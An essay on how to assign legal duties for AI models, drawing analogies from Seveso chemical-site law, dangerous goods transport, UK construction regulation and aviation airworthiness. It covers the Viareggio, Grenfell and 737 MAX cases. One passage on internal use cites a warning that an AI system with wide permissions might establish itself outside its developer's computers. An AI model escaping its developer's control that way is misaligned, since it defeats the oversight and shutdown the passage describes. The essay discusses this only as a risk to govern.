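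The platform in C does not appear because it controlled only access. It could refuse to distribute the medical version but had no say in how the model worked.

At a chemical plant, the operator is usually the same at every stage. One company commissions, modifies and runs the reactor at the same address, so a regulator needs to identify the operator only once. For the AI model, the operator changes at least twice. We also can't use the test to determine who should have prevented the allergy from being left out, since the developer, the firm in B and the hospital each had decisive power over a stage where someone might have caught the omission.

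If the developer had kept the model behind its API, it would have had some decisive power at every stage. By publishing the model, it permanently lost that power over the copies.

### Where the site model holds

Site-based regulation works quite well until the weights leave the developer's control, because during training one company has the knowledge and the authority to stop. Seveso III also provides a precedent for acting early. Its definition of the "presence" of dangerous substances includes those the operator expects to have and those that could foreseeably form if a process ran out of control. A similar rule for AI could require a safety report on a planned model before the developer trains it.

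Unreleased weights resemble a dangerous substance in storage. The developer can decide which data centres hold a copy, limit who may open the files and record every transfer. An inspector would need to check those records as well as the stored files, because a thief who copied the weights would leave the originals in place. If the developer leased the data centre, the inspector would also need a legal right to enter a building that someone else owns.

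Site-based regulation also suits internal use, where a developer's own staff work with an AI system on the company's computers. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) warns that systems used this way could have wider permissions than usual and might establish themselves outside the company's computers, which would be the AI equivalent of a leak. The developer is the obvious party to prevent this, since it sets the permissions, can monitor the system and can shut it down.

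### How Seveso treats a hazard that moves

Seveso III does not cover chemicals once they leave the site. Article 2 excludes transport by road, rail, inland waterway, sea and air outside the establishments it covers, along with temporary storage directly related to the journey. It also excludes loading and unloading at docks, wharves and marshalling yards, and pipelines outside establishments. The directive covers a tank wagon of chlorine while it stands on the plant's private siding. When the wagon joins the main line, the rules on carrying dangerous goods apply instead, although the chlorine is just as poisonous.

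Major-accident law does not have to be limited to fixed sites. Switzerland does not apply the Seveso directive, and its own ordinance on major accidents covers transport routes, pipelines and dangerous microorganisms, according to the *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025), a study for a proposed particle accelerator near Geneva. Microorganisms are a useful comparison for AI because they can multiply after they escape. But a model that anyone can download lacks the fixed route and known owner that a railway has.

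Site-based duties for AI end when a model is released, just as those for chlorine end at the plant gate. This limit is therefore not a serious objection to them. But other duties cover chlorine once it leaves the plant, and lawmakers would need something similar for AI.

### Could one operator per developer be enough?

One reply is that the problem is easier than it looks, because only a few well-known companies can train the most capable models. The law could name each of these developers as the operator of its own models, wherever the computers are. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, thinks EU regulators have probably already relied on a similar approach, in which the European Commission can simply decide that the rules cover a new OpenAI model. Kryś and colleagues also expect the largest computing companies to stay ahead, even if decentralised training improves.

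This argument is strong when the worry is a new and dangerous capability, because that is likely to appear first at one of these companies. They also have the experts to test for it and the money to take precautions. For training, unreleased weights and hosted models, treating each developer as one operator seems about right.

The list of companies may not stay short, however. Caputo argues that regulators could find the leading developers partly because progress depended on ever larger training runs, which only a few companies could afford. If progress comes increasingly from other methods, such as giving a model more computing time to reason about its answers, many more companies may produce frontier models, and a regulator that watched only the companies it already knew would miss some of them.

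The approach also leaves out anyone who changes or uses a model after the developer has lost control of it. In the running example, a duty on the developer in A might have prevented the break-ins, or at least made them harder, because the developer chose to publish the weights. It would have done less for the patient in D, because the developer had never seen the medical version or the hospital's records.

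## How does dangerous goods law share duties among sender, carrier and receiver?

When a tank wagon of chlorine leaves the plant, narrower duties on everyone who handles the load replace the site operator's duty. For road transport, the Agreement concerning the International Carriage of Dangerous Goods by Road (ADR) sets out these duties. It was concluded in Geneva in 1957, and Wikipedia's *ADR (treaty)* lists 55 parties as of 2025. Similar rules cover rail (RID) and inland waterways (ADN), and a 2008 EU directive applies all three within member states.

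Under Chapter 1.4 of ADR, every participant must take appropriate measures against foreseeable dangers and call the emergency services if public safety is at immediate risk. The chapter also lists particular duties for each role. *Carriage of Dangerous Goods by Road*, a draft guide by Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, explains that a company can have several roles. An ink manufacturer that delivers in its own lorry is both consignor (the sender) and carrier. If it uses a courier, the courier is the carrier.

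### The duties in the order a load travels

Suppose a chemical company sends solvent to a paint factory, partly in drums and partly in a road tanker.

- The consignor, here the chemical company, classifies the solvent, checks that ADR permits its carriage and gives the carrier the documents. It may use only packaging and tanks approved for that substance.
- The packer puts the solvent into drums, follows the rules on which substances can share a package, and marks and labels the drums.
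- The filler fills the tanker. It first checks the tank's condition and the date of its next test, and afterwards makes sure that the closures don't leak.
- The loader puts the drums on the lorry. It must not hand over a damaged package, and it must keep apart goods that ADR forbids on the same vehicle.
- The carrier checks the documents, the weight, the warning plates and the safety equipment, and looks for leaks and other obvious defects. It must also use a trained driver.
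- The unloader compares the documents with the labels, looks for damage, and removes any dangerous residue afterwards.
- The consignee, here the paint factory, may not delay accepting the goods without a compelling reason. After unloading, it must check that it has met the ADR requirements that apply to it.

Some of these duties overlap. For example, both the filler and the carrier check the tank's test date, so one can catch the other's mistake. A consignor that hires a packer or filler must still take appropriate measures to ensure that the consignment complies.

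The parties to ADR revise the list every two years. According to Conrad (2024), of the intergovernmental rail organisation OTIF, the 2025 rules newly require consignors of refrigerated liquefied gases in tanks to ensure that somebody determines the "actual holding time". This is roughly how long the tank can contain the gas before the rising pressure opens a valve.

### One number for the whole journey

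The consignor classifies the load under a four-digit UN number. Petrol is UN 1203, and liquefied petroleum gas often travels as UN 1965. Each number has an entry in a table in ADR that sets out the hazard class, the labels, the permitted packaging and tanks, and any special rules for loading. The packer and driver can therefore look up the number and follow the instructions without repeating the consignor's tests.

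The number also appears on the transport document, along with the substance's official name, class and quantity, and the names and addresses of the consignor and consignee. HSE's *Consignment procedures* notes that this document may not be in English, which is one reason ADR fixes the order of the main entries. On international journeys, tankers display the number on orange plates, so a firefighter can identify the load even if the driver is unconscious.

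This system is vulnerable to errors at the start, which affect everyone later in the chain. If the consignor gives the wrong UN number, the packer may choose the wrong drums and the fire brigade may use the wrong foam. Liability law gives the consignor a further reason to be careful. Under the CMR convention on road haulage contracts, the sender pays for loss caused by inadequate or inaccurate particulars, according to a legal textbook on i-law.

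### When a party may rely on others

A carrier cannot analyse the contents of every drum. According to HSA's guide, it may rely on other participants for four matters: whether ADR permits carriage of the goods, whether the required information is complete, whether the vehicle is overloaded, and whether it has the right labels and plates. The carrier must check the tank's test date itself. It must also look for obvious defects, although ADR now accepts a packing certificate for a loaded container.

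The consignor may similarly rely on others for the classification, the documents, the suitability of the packaging and the state of empty tanks.

Broadly, a party may rely on others for what it cannot easily find out, but must check what is in front of it. One exception is that a carrier may rely on others about its lorry's weight, though it could weigh the lorry itself. British enforcement also makes the right to rely on others less secure. According to HSE, a carrier that travels with faulty documents on the face of it commits an offence, even though the consignor was responsible for supplying them. Inspectors then ask who was "best placed to ensure compliance". Carriers therefore have good reason to read the papers, but they cannot always tell in advance whom the inspector will hold responsible.

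### Stopping, reporting and enforcement

If the carrier notices a breach of ADR before departure, it may not forward the load until the breach is corrected. If it notices a breach during the journey that could jeopardise safety, it must stop as soon as possible, given the traffic and where it can safely leave the vehicle. For example, a driver who sees solvent dripping from a valve should not stop in a tunnel, but cannot carry on to meet a delivery time. These duties apply only to breaches the carrier notices, so they do not cover hidden faults.

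Many companies in the chain must appoint a dangerous goods safety adviser, who has passed an examination, monitors compliance and reports to management every year. HSE's *ADR, CDG Regs and Dangerous Goods Safety Advisors* lists carriers, packers, fillers, loaders and unloaders among those that need an adviser, and ADR has since added consignors. Small loads are exempt, as are some businesses that only occasionally move dangerous goods. The adviser does not take over the company's legal duties.

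After a serious accident, the company responsible for that stage of the journey must make sure the national authority receives a report within a month. If other countries need to know, the authority informs the United Nations body that administers ADR, so a fault found by a paint factory can lead to a change in the rules for everyone.

ADR has no enforcement provisions, so each country supplies its own inspectors, offences and penalties. Britain's regulations refer to ADR for almost all the technical detail. National law can also provide for a sender that the country's authorities cannot reach. According to HSA, the consignor must have a place of business in Ireland, and if nobody meets this requirement, the consignee takes over the consignor's duties.

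### Viareggio

Late on 29 June 2009, a freight train with 14 tank wagons of liquefied petroleum gas derailed in Viareggio station in Tuscany after an axle on the first wagon broke. Five wagons overturned, and a piece of steel beside the track tore open the first tank. The gas spread into nearby streets and exploded, killing 32 people.

Italy's rail accident investigators, the Direzione Generale per le Investigazioni ferroviarie, reported in March 2012 that the axle had failed from fatigue. The tank was built in 2004 and leak-tested four months before the accident, but the axle dated from 1974. The fault was in the wagon, which many parties had handled, and the load's classification as UN 1965 played no part in the accident.

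Assonime's *Di cosa rispondono gli amministratori nelle organizzazioni complesse?* (2023), a commentary by an association of Italian companies, sets out who did what. The sentences below are those that Il Post's *Le condanne definitive per la strage di Viareggio del 2009* (2026) and L'Unione Sarda's *Viareggio massacre* give for people at these companies:

| Company | Its part | Prison sentences |
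|---|---|---|
| GATX Rail Austria | Owned the wagon and hired it out | 5 years 4 months to 6 years |
| Jungenthal, a German workshop | Overhauled the axle | About 4½ years |
| Cima Riparazioni | Fitted the axle to the wagon | 2 years 10 months |
| Cargo Chemical | Hired the wagon from GATX | 4 years |
| RFI | Managed the track | 4 years 2 months for one former chief executive, 5 years for another |

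Trenitalia ran the train. Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, dismissed the appeal of Trenitalia's former chief executive in January 2024 (Cimmarusti, 2024, *Viareggio massacre, Moretti responsible but postponement to the Appeal*). The court ended the case in June 2026 by rejecting the remaining appeals, including one by Mauro Moretti, who had run RFI and then its parent company, Ferrovie dello Stato.

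The trials took so long that the manslaughter charges expired, and the final convictions were mainly for negligently causing a rail disaster. The case against the companies failed because it depended on a breach of workplace safety law, and the Court of Cassation decided in 2021 that the deaths did not involve one.

The Italian defendants' main argument was that they had relied on the certified German workshop that overhauled the axle, because EU rules on mutual recognition prevented them from checking its work again. According to Trasporti-Italia's *Viareggio*, GATX said at first that it only leased out wagons and that maintenance was to blame.

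The Court of Cassation held that the companies using the wagon should have obtained its maintenance history before letting it run. No written rule required this for foreign wagons, but RFI already demanded that history for Italian ones, and the German rail authority had described seven accidents caused by badly maintained axles.

Assonime objects that companies could not have known about an unwritten duty, and that paperwork would not have revealed the crack, since two similar failures occurred on Trenitalia's own wagons, which had the file. The point about paperwork is fair when the file is complete. But if nobody could produce this axle's history, refusing the wagon would have prevented the derailment. Two days after the accident, the railway group suspended GATX's wagons until it received certified information about their components, Blitz Quotidiano reported, so asking for the papers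 was evidently practicable, whatever EU law allowed.

Chapter 1.4 would probably not have prevented the accident, since a carrier looking for obvious defects was unlikely to find a fatigue crack. The courts used general negligence law to cover what the chapter did not, but the companies learned exactly what they should have done only after 32 people had died.

EU railway law now requires every wagon to have an "entity in charge of maintenance", which may be its owner, a railway company or a specialist firm. The entity can send an axle to an outside workshop, but it remains responsible for managing the maintenance and keeping the records. The EU created the role in December 2008 and gave member states until the end of 2010 to introduce it, so it came too late for the Viareggio accident. Certification of these entities followed in 2011 for freight wagons. The Italian investigators still wanted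 carriers and track managers to check on the certified entity, and they recommended destroying any axle whose history nobody could trace.

### Model documentation as the transport document

A similar division of duties for AI might look like this in the running example:

| Transport role | Party | Comparable duty |
|---|---|---|
| Consignor | Developer in A | Test the model and document its dangerous capabilities and known faults |
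| Consignor of a new product | Firm in B | Test the medical version and write new documentation for it |
| Carrier | Platform in C | Check that the documentation is there, and stop distribution on learning of a serious fault |
| Consignee | Hospital group in D | Read the documentation, test the model on its own records and report failures |

The firm in B changes the contents, so it is more like a manufacturer than a packer. A manufacturer that buys solvent and turns it into ink has to classify the ink.

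The rules on reliance apply quite well to AI. The firm in B could rely on the developer for facts about the original training, which it cannot check. It could not rely on the developer's safety tests once it had altered the weights. The hospital could rely on both companies for what happened upstream, but it would have to check the summaries against its own patient records.

Somebody should also, like the entity in charge of maintenance, receive reports of faults, correct the model and tell everyone who uses it. The firm in B is the obvious candidate for the medical version, but nobody in the example has been given the task.

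The closest AI equivalent of a transport document is the model card, a description that developers publish alongside a model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the sharing platform Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had fields about safety, but only 21.2% had a policy on acceptable use. The more popular models were no better documented.

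These figures probably overstate the cards' safety content, because the study measured it largely by searching for keywords. A card can include a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any tests. Chae and colleagues found that such warnings were common. They also found that cards often left out which other models had shaped the one described, for example by generating its training data. A firm that builds on such a model cannot fully trace its origins, much like a railway with an untraceable axle.

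Documentation can also get lost when somebody modifies a model and republishes it. Chae and colleagues suggest machine-readable records and digitally signed cards that would stay with a model through later versions. They also propose a standard safety card, a use policy and a licence that makes the policy binding. At present, 61.4% of the models have permissive open-source licences, which allow few restrictions on use.

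They accept that developers may report selectively and that licences are hard to enforce across borders, and they leave open how to measure whether their scheme would reduce misuse. The scheme would also be largely voluntary. A haulage company can refuse a load without papers because the law forbids it to drive without them, whereas EU law requires only some AI developers to document their models for the firms that build on them.

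Better cards would still lack anything like a UN number. Chemists can test a solvent's flash point, and the result holds for every customer in every country. A model that is harmless for drafting letters may be dangerous on a hospital ward, and fine-tuning can change its behaviour without changing its name. A shared classification could perhaps cover a few measurable things, such as how much help a model gives with break-ins, but it could not establish whether the model's summaries are safe for a hospital to use.

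### Known receivers and single loads

A consignment normally has a known receiver, or consignee, whose name and address are on the transport document. ADR makes an exception for delivery rounds where the customers are not known at the start, but the driver still meets each of them. But the developer in A may never learn who has downloaded its published weights. The person in E has not agreed to be a consignee and would ignore a consignee's duties.

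Unlike an AI model, a consignment also cannot be copied. If a driver stops a leaking tanker, that load goes no further, and once the paint factory has used the solvent, the hazard is gone. The platform in C can stop distributing a faulty model, but the hospital's copy will keep running until the hospital learns of the fault and acts on it.

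## How do UK construction rules divide duties between client, designer and contractor?

Several companies work on a building site at once, and each can endanger the others. In Britain, *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015* (2015), known in the industry as CDM, require the client, the party that wants the building, to appoint one designer and one contractor to coordinate everyone else. The regulations apply alongside the general duties of the 1974 Act. The maximum penalty for a breach is an unlimited fine, two years in prison or both, according to *CDM 2015* (2017), a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

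### One building project

Suppose a furniture company wants a three-storey office on the site of an old petrol station. It hires an architect and a main contractor. The architect brings in a structural engineer, and the contractor brings in scaffolders, roofers and electricians.

The furniture company is the client. It must make suitable arrangements for managing the project and allow enough time and money, so it shouldn't set a deadline that the roofers could meet only by working in high winds. It must also give every designer and contractor it is considering, not just those it appoints, the information it has or could reasonably find out about the site, such as where the old fuel tanks lie. The company must notify HSE before building starts if the job will take more than 500 person-days. Twelve people working for 60 days would take 720.

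A designer is anyone who prepares or changes a design in the course of business. Architects and engineers are designers, and a client that specifies a particular cladding panel can be one too. Designers must eliminate foreseeable risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and reduce or control those that remain. Suppose the first drawing puts the air-conditioning units at the edge of the roof, where a technician servicing them could fall. Moving the units to the ground eliminates that risk. If there is no room on the ground, the architect can move them to the middle of the roof or add a guard rail, and must tell the others on the project about any remaining danger.

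The designer's duty protects people who build, maintain or clean the building. HSE's *Summary of duties under Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 (CDM 2015)* adds the use of the finished building, but the regulation covers users only if the building is "a structure designed as a workplace". It therefore protects the staff of an office but not the residents of a block of flats.

Because more than one contractor will work on the office, the client must appoint a principal designer and a principal contractor in writing. The principal designer must be a designer with control over the pre-construction phase, in this case the architect. The architect coordinates safety during design and makes sure the other designers meet their duties. The principal contractor writes the safety plan for the building work, coordinates the trades and keeps unauthorised people off the site. The roofers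 and electricians remain responsible for their own work, but they must follow the principal contractor's directions.

Designers and contractors must not accept a job they lack the skills to do. They also must not start work until they are satisfied that the client knows its duties. This rule is sensible because most clients have never commissioned a building.

The principal designer also compiles a health and safety file with the information that anyone working on the building later will need. If the contractor left a fuel tank in the ground, the file should show where it is. The client receives the file at the end of the project and must pass it to the buyer if it sells the building. A buyer who adds a storey ten years later starts a new project with new appointments, but can use the file to locate the tank.

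### When the client appoints nobody

If the furniture company, as client, fails to appoint a principal designer or a principal contractor, it must carry out the duties of the vacant post itself. An inspector therefore always has somebody to hold responsible.

If the client is domestic, however, such as a homeowner having a loft converted, the client's duties normally pass to the contractor or, if there are several, to the principal contractor. If the homeowner appoints nobody, the designer in control of the design phase automatically becomes the principal designer, and the contractor in control of the building work becomes the principal contractor. HSE's *Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 (CDM 2015)* (2014), the official assessment of the costs and benefits, justifies this on the grounds that contractors already know the work and the rules and are on site anyway, whereas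 each homeowner would have to learn everything from scratch. HSE's early estimate was that leaving the duties with homeowners would cost them £170 million a year. Its final estimate for the rule it chose was £9.8 million a year, most of it falling on businesses.

CDM also has a rule for designs made abroad, where British inspectors have little power. If a main contractor established in Britain orders the drawings for a steel frame from an engineer in Poland, the contractor must ensure that the designer's duties are met, because it commissioned the design. If whoever commissioned the design is also abroad, the client must do this, unless it is a domestic client. The Irish rule on dangerous goods is similar: the consignee takes over the sender's duties when the sender has no place of business in Ireland.

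### Why the separate coordinator went

The 2007 version of the regulations had a "CDM coordinator" instead of a principal designer. The client appointed the coordinator, who gave advice, passed information between the designers and contractors, and prepared the file. The coordinator could be an outside consultant with no other role in the project.

HSE decided that the coordinator role was not working. Clients often appointed coordinators too late for them to do much coordination, and many coordinators never became part of the project team. An evaluation found that they were often seen as adding significant cost but no value. HSE wanted the job to go to someone who already had influence over the design. It estimated that this would save £578 on an average large project, compared with a typical coordinator's fee of £3,150.

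A narrow majority of respondents to the public consultation, 52%, supported the change, according to CMS's *The end of an independent CDM coordinator*, but more than 500 of the 1,427 responses came from coordinators, who stood to lose work. The more serious objection was that designers might not want the role. HSE partly accepted this, and assumed that 40% of the projects complying with the rules would still hire an outsider in the first year, falling to 20% by the third. In 2017 Lewis Silkin reported that people were still confused about who should be principal designer.

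### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. A refurbishment completed the year before had covered the building in aluminium panels with a polyethylene core, which burns readily. *The refurbishment of Grenfell Tower* (2024), one volume of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, found that the choice of these panels was the main reason the fire spread so quickly.

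The client was the Tenant Management Organisation (TMO), which ran the council's housing. Studio E was the architect, Rydon the main contractor, Harley the cladding subcontractor and Exova the fire engineer. The council's building control department had to check the work against the Building Regulations, which require external walls to adequately resist the spread of fire.

As lead designer, Studio E was responsible for choosing the materials and coordinating the other designers' work. It had no significant experience of cladding tall blocks of flats, and its project architect admitted in an email that the firm was "a little green on process and technicality". He did not study the official guidance on fire in external walls. Nobody at Studio E checked that the materials it specified complied with the regulations. Its witnesses told the Inquiry that checking this was the job of others, including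 Exova, Harley and building control.

The building control officer trusted Studio E and Exova because he had worked with them before, while Studio E, the architect, was relying on him to catch its mistakes. He never obtained full details of the cladding, made no visits between mid-May and mid-August 2015, and approved the finished building in July 2016. He was badly overworked, and the Inquiry also blamed his managers. Exova's fire safety strategy for the refurbished tower might have exposed the problem with the cladding, but Exova never completed it and the officer did not ask for the missing advice.

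Richard Millett, the Inquiry's lead lawyer, called the firms' evidence a "merry-go-round of buck-passing" (ABC News, *Survivors hope for answers as an inquiry delivers its report*). Studio E thought somebody else was responsible for making sure the materials were suitable. The Inquiry rejected this view and found that, although other firms had obligations of their own, Studio E had an overriding contractual duty to do so.

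CDM did not cause this failure and would probably not have prevented it. Studio E wrote its specification in 2013 and early 2014, when the 2007 version of CDM was still in force. The Building Regulations were the main protection for residents. Dangerous goods law lists what a carrier may rely on the sender for, but CDM has no such list. A list like that might have helped here by making clear that the officer could not rely on an architect's word for the cladding.

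The health and safety file is a better test of CDM, because the rules changed during the project. Artelia, the coordinator, began gathering documents in February 2015, at least six months after site work started, and made little progress. HSE had complained about exactly this. From April the TMO had six months to appoint a principal designer. In July Artelia sent the TMO a form naming itself as principal designer, but in late September, according to the TMO's project manager, it said its insurance did not cover the role. The Inquiry found that Artelia was unwilling to take the role anyway. The project manager asked Rydon and others, but all refused.

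So the TMO became principal designer itself, as the default rule would also have required. It turned down Artelia's offer of an adviser to check the file and asked Rydon to complete it. Rydon passed the work to another company, which produced three pages of references to a building manual. The TMO's project manager noticed some gaps but made no serious effort to have them filled. The Inquiry called the result "incomplete, confusing and thoroughly unhelpful". It took no view on whether a complete file would have made a difference on the night of the fire.

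On this project the role was always legally filled, but nobody did the work properly. The case shows that the default rule can give a role to a client that lacks the expertise to perform it. We can't infer from it how often the rule fails, because it is a single project that became famous for going wrong.

### Building safety law after the fire

The government responded partly by adding more duty holders. Under *The Building Regulations etc. (Amendment) (England) Regulations 2023* (2023), every project covered by the Building Regulations has a client, designers and contractors with specific duties to comply with those regulations. Projects with several contractors also have a principal designer and a principal contractor. The architects' institute RIBA notes that the roles are modelled on those in CDM, and the same firms may hold both sets. But CDM is mainly about preventing accidents during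 the work, as Devonshires' *Important changes to the Building Regulations* explains, while the new duties are about whether the finished building meets the regulations, including those on the fire resistance of its walls.

The 2023 regulations put much more emphasis on competence. The client must take all reasonable steps to check that a principal designer is capable, and a company in that role must name a suitable individual to manage it. A firm that is no longer competent must say so. For a tall block of flats, whoever hires a firm must ask about serious sanctions in the previous five years, including any public inquiry's finding that the firm's action or inaction resulted in deaths.

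The default rule is much the same as before. A client that doesn't appoint a principal designer, or doesn't replace one who leaves, must do the job itself until it appoints someone. Under it, the TMO could still have ended up with the role. As a further safeguard, the Inquiry recommended that a senior manager of the principal designer sign a statement supporting each application to build or refurbish a higher-risk building (described by RIBA).

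Once people live in a higher-risk building, another law, the *Building Safety Act 2022*, gives it an "accountable person". Kennedys' *The Building Safety Act 2022 the accountable person* describes a higher-risk building as one at least 18 metres or seven storeys high with two or more homes. The accountable person is normally whoever owns the structure or shared parts, or is legally obliged to repair them. If several companies qualify, the one responsible for the structure and exterior is the principal accountable person, who registers the building and prepares a safety case report.

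According to Clyde & Co's *Building Safety Act 2022* (2022), the role is meant to protect residents from being caught in disputes between landlords, managers and builders over who should fix a danger. Nobody has to make an appointment. Morvan, a building consultant, points out that ownership and repairing obligations settle who has the role, so a company can neither apply for it nor choose it. The firms that declined to be principal designer at Grenfell could not have declined this role. If the leases are unclear, a tribunal can decide who has it before anyone is hurt, whereas at Buncefield the court had to work out who was in control after the depot had exploded.

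The drawback is that an owner may know little about fire safety. It can hire experts, but then, like the TMO, it has trouble judging their work. Naming the accountable person also does not settle who pays for repairs. When the Inquiry reported in 2024, ABC News found that disputes over money were still delaying the removal of dangerous cladding from some buildings.

### Who is the client for an AI system?

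Under CDM, the client is whoever has the work done. If a hospital group orders a system for summarising patient records, the group is the client, even though the supplier builds the system on another company's model. The group would have to allow time for testing and tell the supplier about its patients, its record formats and how doctors will use the summaries. The supplier would be the principal designer, because it decides how the parts fit together.

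Many hospitals will buy a finished product instead. The nearest equivalent in construction is a property developer that puts up an office block and then looks for a buyer. HSE's *What do I need to do?* counts property developers as clients. Using the parties in the running example, the roles would be:

| Arrangement | Client | Party in control of the design |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital group in D orders a system from the firm in B | Hospital group | Firm in B |
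| The firm in B builds a system for any hospital to use | Firm in B | Firm in B |
| The hospital group downloads the original model and its own staff adapt it | Hospital group | Hospital group |

The running example is the second case, so the hospital is more like the buyer of a finished building. It should receive a file listing the known weaknesses, including any tendency to leave out allergies. If its staff later rewrite the system's instructions or connect it to the prescribing software, they are changing the design and starting a new project. This view is useful for AI systems because their owners often change them after the first tests.

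The developer in A is not in the table, though it made the most important component. CDM treats the maker of a product as a designer only if the product is intended for a particular structure. A general-purpose model is more like a standard cladding panel, which the factory sells for any building. The designer who chooses the panel has to judge whether it is suitable.

That approach depends on reliable information from the manufacturer. The officer at Grenfell knew that manufacturers tended to present fire tests misleadingly, but he did not think he was competent to examine the data. The firm in B would have a harder task, because it cannot check the original training. A law based on CDM would therefore need a separate duty on the developer to test its model and disclose the results. Otherwise, the firm in B would be answerable for faults it had little chance of finding.

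### Would a default rule keep AI roles from staying empty?

In the running example, nobody was assigned to collect fault reports and correct the medical version. A default rule would at least give the task to someone. If the hospital group ordered a system and appointed no coordinator, it would become the coordinator, and a health inspector would know whom to ask. The rule would also give the group a strong reason to appoint a capable firm.

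But this works well only if a capable firm is willing to take the job. At Grenfell all the firms refused, and AI suppliers might have similar worries about insurance. A large hospital group might manage the job itself, but a village surgery could not. CDM would still treat the surgery as a commercial client because it is a business, however little it knows about software.

The domestic rule seems a better model for such clients. The surgery would keep the duties it can perform, such as describing its patients and reporting mistakes. The technical duties would pass automatically to whichever firm controlled the design. Some suppliers would raise their prices or stop selling to small practices, but without the transfer the surgery would hold technical duties it could not carry out.

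The rule on foreign designs has the opposite effect. The firm in B is outside country D, so a regulator in D might want the hospital or surgery that ordered the system to ensure that the firm met its duties. The regulator would then have someone in its own jurisdiction to hold responsible, but the technical burden would return to the party least able to carry it. The buyer could make independent testing a condition of the contract. A large hospital group might well get that term, but a single surgery probably would not.

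CDM relies heavily on contracts. The furniture company knows the architect and the main contractor, and can refuse to pay them if the work is poor. The main contractor has the same power over the roofers. But the TMO had a contract with Rydon and still received a useless file.

Once the developer in A has published its model, it has no such relationship with the people who use it. The firm in B downloaded the weights without paying or signing a contract, and the hospital may never have heard of the developer. If the developer discovers a month later that the model drops details from long documents, it can post a warning but has no list of users to send it to.

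## How does aviation divide duties between an aircraft's designer and its operators?

Aviation law requires the company that designed an aircraft to deal with design faults for as long as it holds the design certificate, and the aircraft normally cannot fly without a certificate holder. Airlines must report faults and carry out the repairs. For this to work, manufacturers and authorities need to know who is flying each aircraft.

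An aircraft is airworthy if it matches an approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. Continuing airworthiness covers everything that keeps it airworthy throughout its working life, such as inspections, repairs and corrections to the design. A type certificate is an authority's approval of the design, and its holder is usually the manufacturer.

### The type certificate

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues type certificates under rules known as Part 21. A certificate covers the drawings, materials, manufacturing methods, operating limits and maintenance instructions. The applicant must normally be an approved design organisation. It must also flight-test most types of aircraft, for at least 300 hours if the turbine engines are of a type that no certified aircraft has used before.

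One type certificate covers every aircraft built to the design, though each aircraft also needs its own certificate of airworthiness. The type certificate has no expiry date, but it stays valid only while the holder meets its obligations. For example, the holder of a certificate for a large aeroplane must keep the programme for preventing dangerous metal fatigue valid throughout the aeroplane's operational life. The holder may transfer the certificate only to a company that can take over these duties.

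### One defect from report to repair

Suppose an airline's mechanics find a crack in a bracket that supports a wing flap. EASA's *Annex I (Part-M)*, the EU rules on keeping aircraft airworthy, requires the airline to report a defect that endangers flight safety to the authority in the country where the aircraft is registered and to the holder of the type certificate. The airline must do this within 72 hours of identifying the defect. If an outside workshop found the crack, the workshop must also tell the airline.

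Point 21.A.3A of Part 21 requires the certificate holder to have a system for collecting, investigating and analysing such reports, including reports of near misses. The holder must also tell known operators how to use the system. One cracked bracket might result from a hard landing. If airlines in three countries find the same crack, the design is probably at fault, but the certificate holder may be the only one who has seen all three reports. Once the holder recognises a possible danger, it has 72 hours to tell EASA. The agency expects initial findings within 30 days of being told and encourages a full analysis within three months.

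The agency must issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or correct the aircraft, if it finds that the defect is unsafe and that other aircraft are likely to have or develop it. The directive identifies the affected aircraft and sets a deadline. The certificate holder proposes the remedy, such as a stronger bracket. After the agency approves the remedy, the holder gives instructions to all owners or operators it knows about.

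Each airline must then carry out the directive and record that it has done so. Under point M.A.201, a licensed airline must normally hold its own approval as a continuing airworthiness management organisation, which plans maintenance and tracks directives. An approved maintenance organisation, either the airline itself or a contractor, replaces the bracket. The contractor is responsible for its own work, but under EASA's guidance the airline is "ultimately responsible" for its aircraft. An airline that leases an aircraft takes over the owner's duties if the registration document names it or the lease provides for this. After the Viareggio accident, the courts had to decide who should have checked the leased wagon's history.

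The other aircraft may keep flying until the deadline, so the authority has to decide how long it can allow. EASA's guidance for large aeroplanes starts from a target of at most one catastrophe from airworthiness causes in ten million flights or flying hours. If a defect multiplies the normal risk by *k* for a fraction *f* of an aircraft's life, it multiplies the average risk over the whole life by

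1 + *f*(*k* − 1).

An aircraft that spent a tenth of its life at ten times the normal risk would have an average lifetime risk 1.9 times the normal level. The guidance suggests that an increase of about one third would be more suitable. The aircraft could then spend 1/27 of its life at ten times the normal risk, or about 2,200 hours if it flies 60,000. The deadline for fixing any single defect should be shorter, because other defects will probably turn up later.

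### The state of design and the state of registry

At least two authorities oversee a Boeing aircraft on the Indonesian register. The United States is the state of design because it has jurisdiction over Boeing, and Indonesia is the state of registry. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, requires the airline to maintain the aircraft under procedures acceptable to the state of registry. The state of design oversees the manufacturer and must send states of registry any generally applicable information it finds necessary for the aircraft's continuing safety, often as airworthiness directives. For European designs, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency carries out the state of design's duties, while national authorities oversee individual aircraft.

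Brazil pointed out a gap in this arrangement in a 2022 paper for ICAO's assembly, *State of Design Responsibilities on Mandatory Continuing Airworthiness Information (MCAI)*. Manufacturers also publish manuals and service bulletins, and states of registry often make these compulsory. But the state of design does not have to supply them, so airlines get them under commercial contracts. An airline in a dispute with the manufacturer could be legally required to follow a bulletin it cannot obtain.

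### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and the position of these engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, so a single faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

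On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots repeatedly pulled the nose up but lost control, and all 189 people on board died.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would not need to know about MCAS because they already had a procedure for a tail that moved by itself, which was to switch off its motor. This argument has some merit, since a different Lion Air crew had done that on the same aircraft the day before the crash and landed safely. But MCAS kept stopping and starting while other alarms were sounding, so pilots might not recognise the emergency they had trained for.

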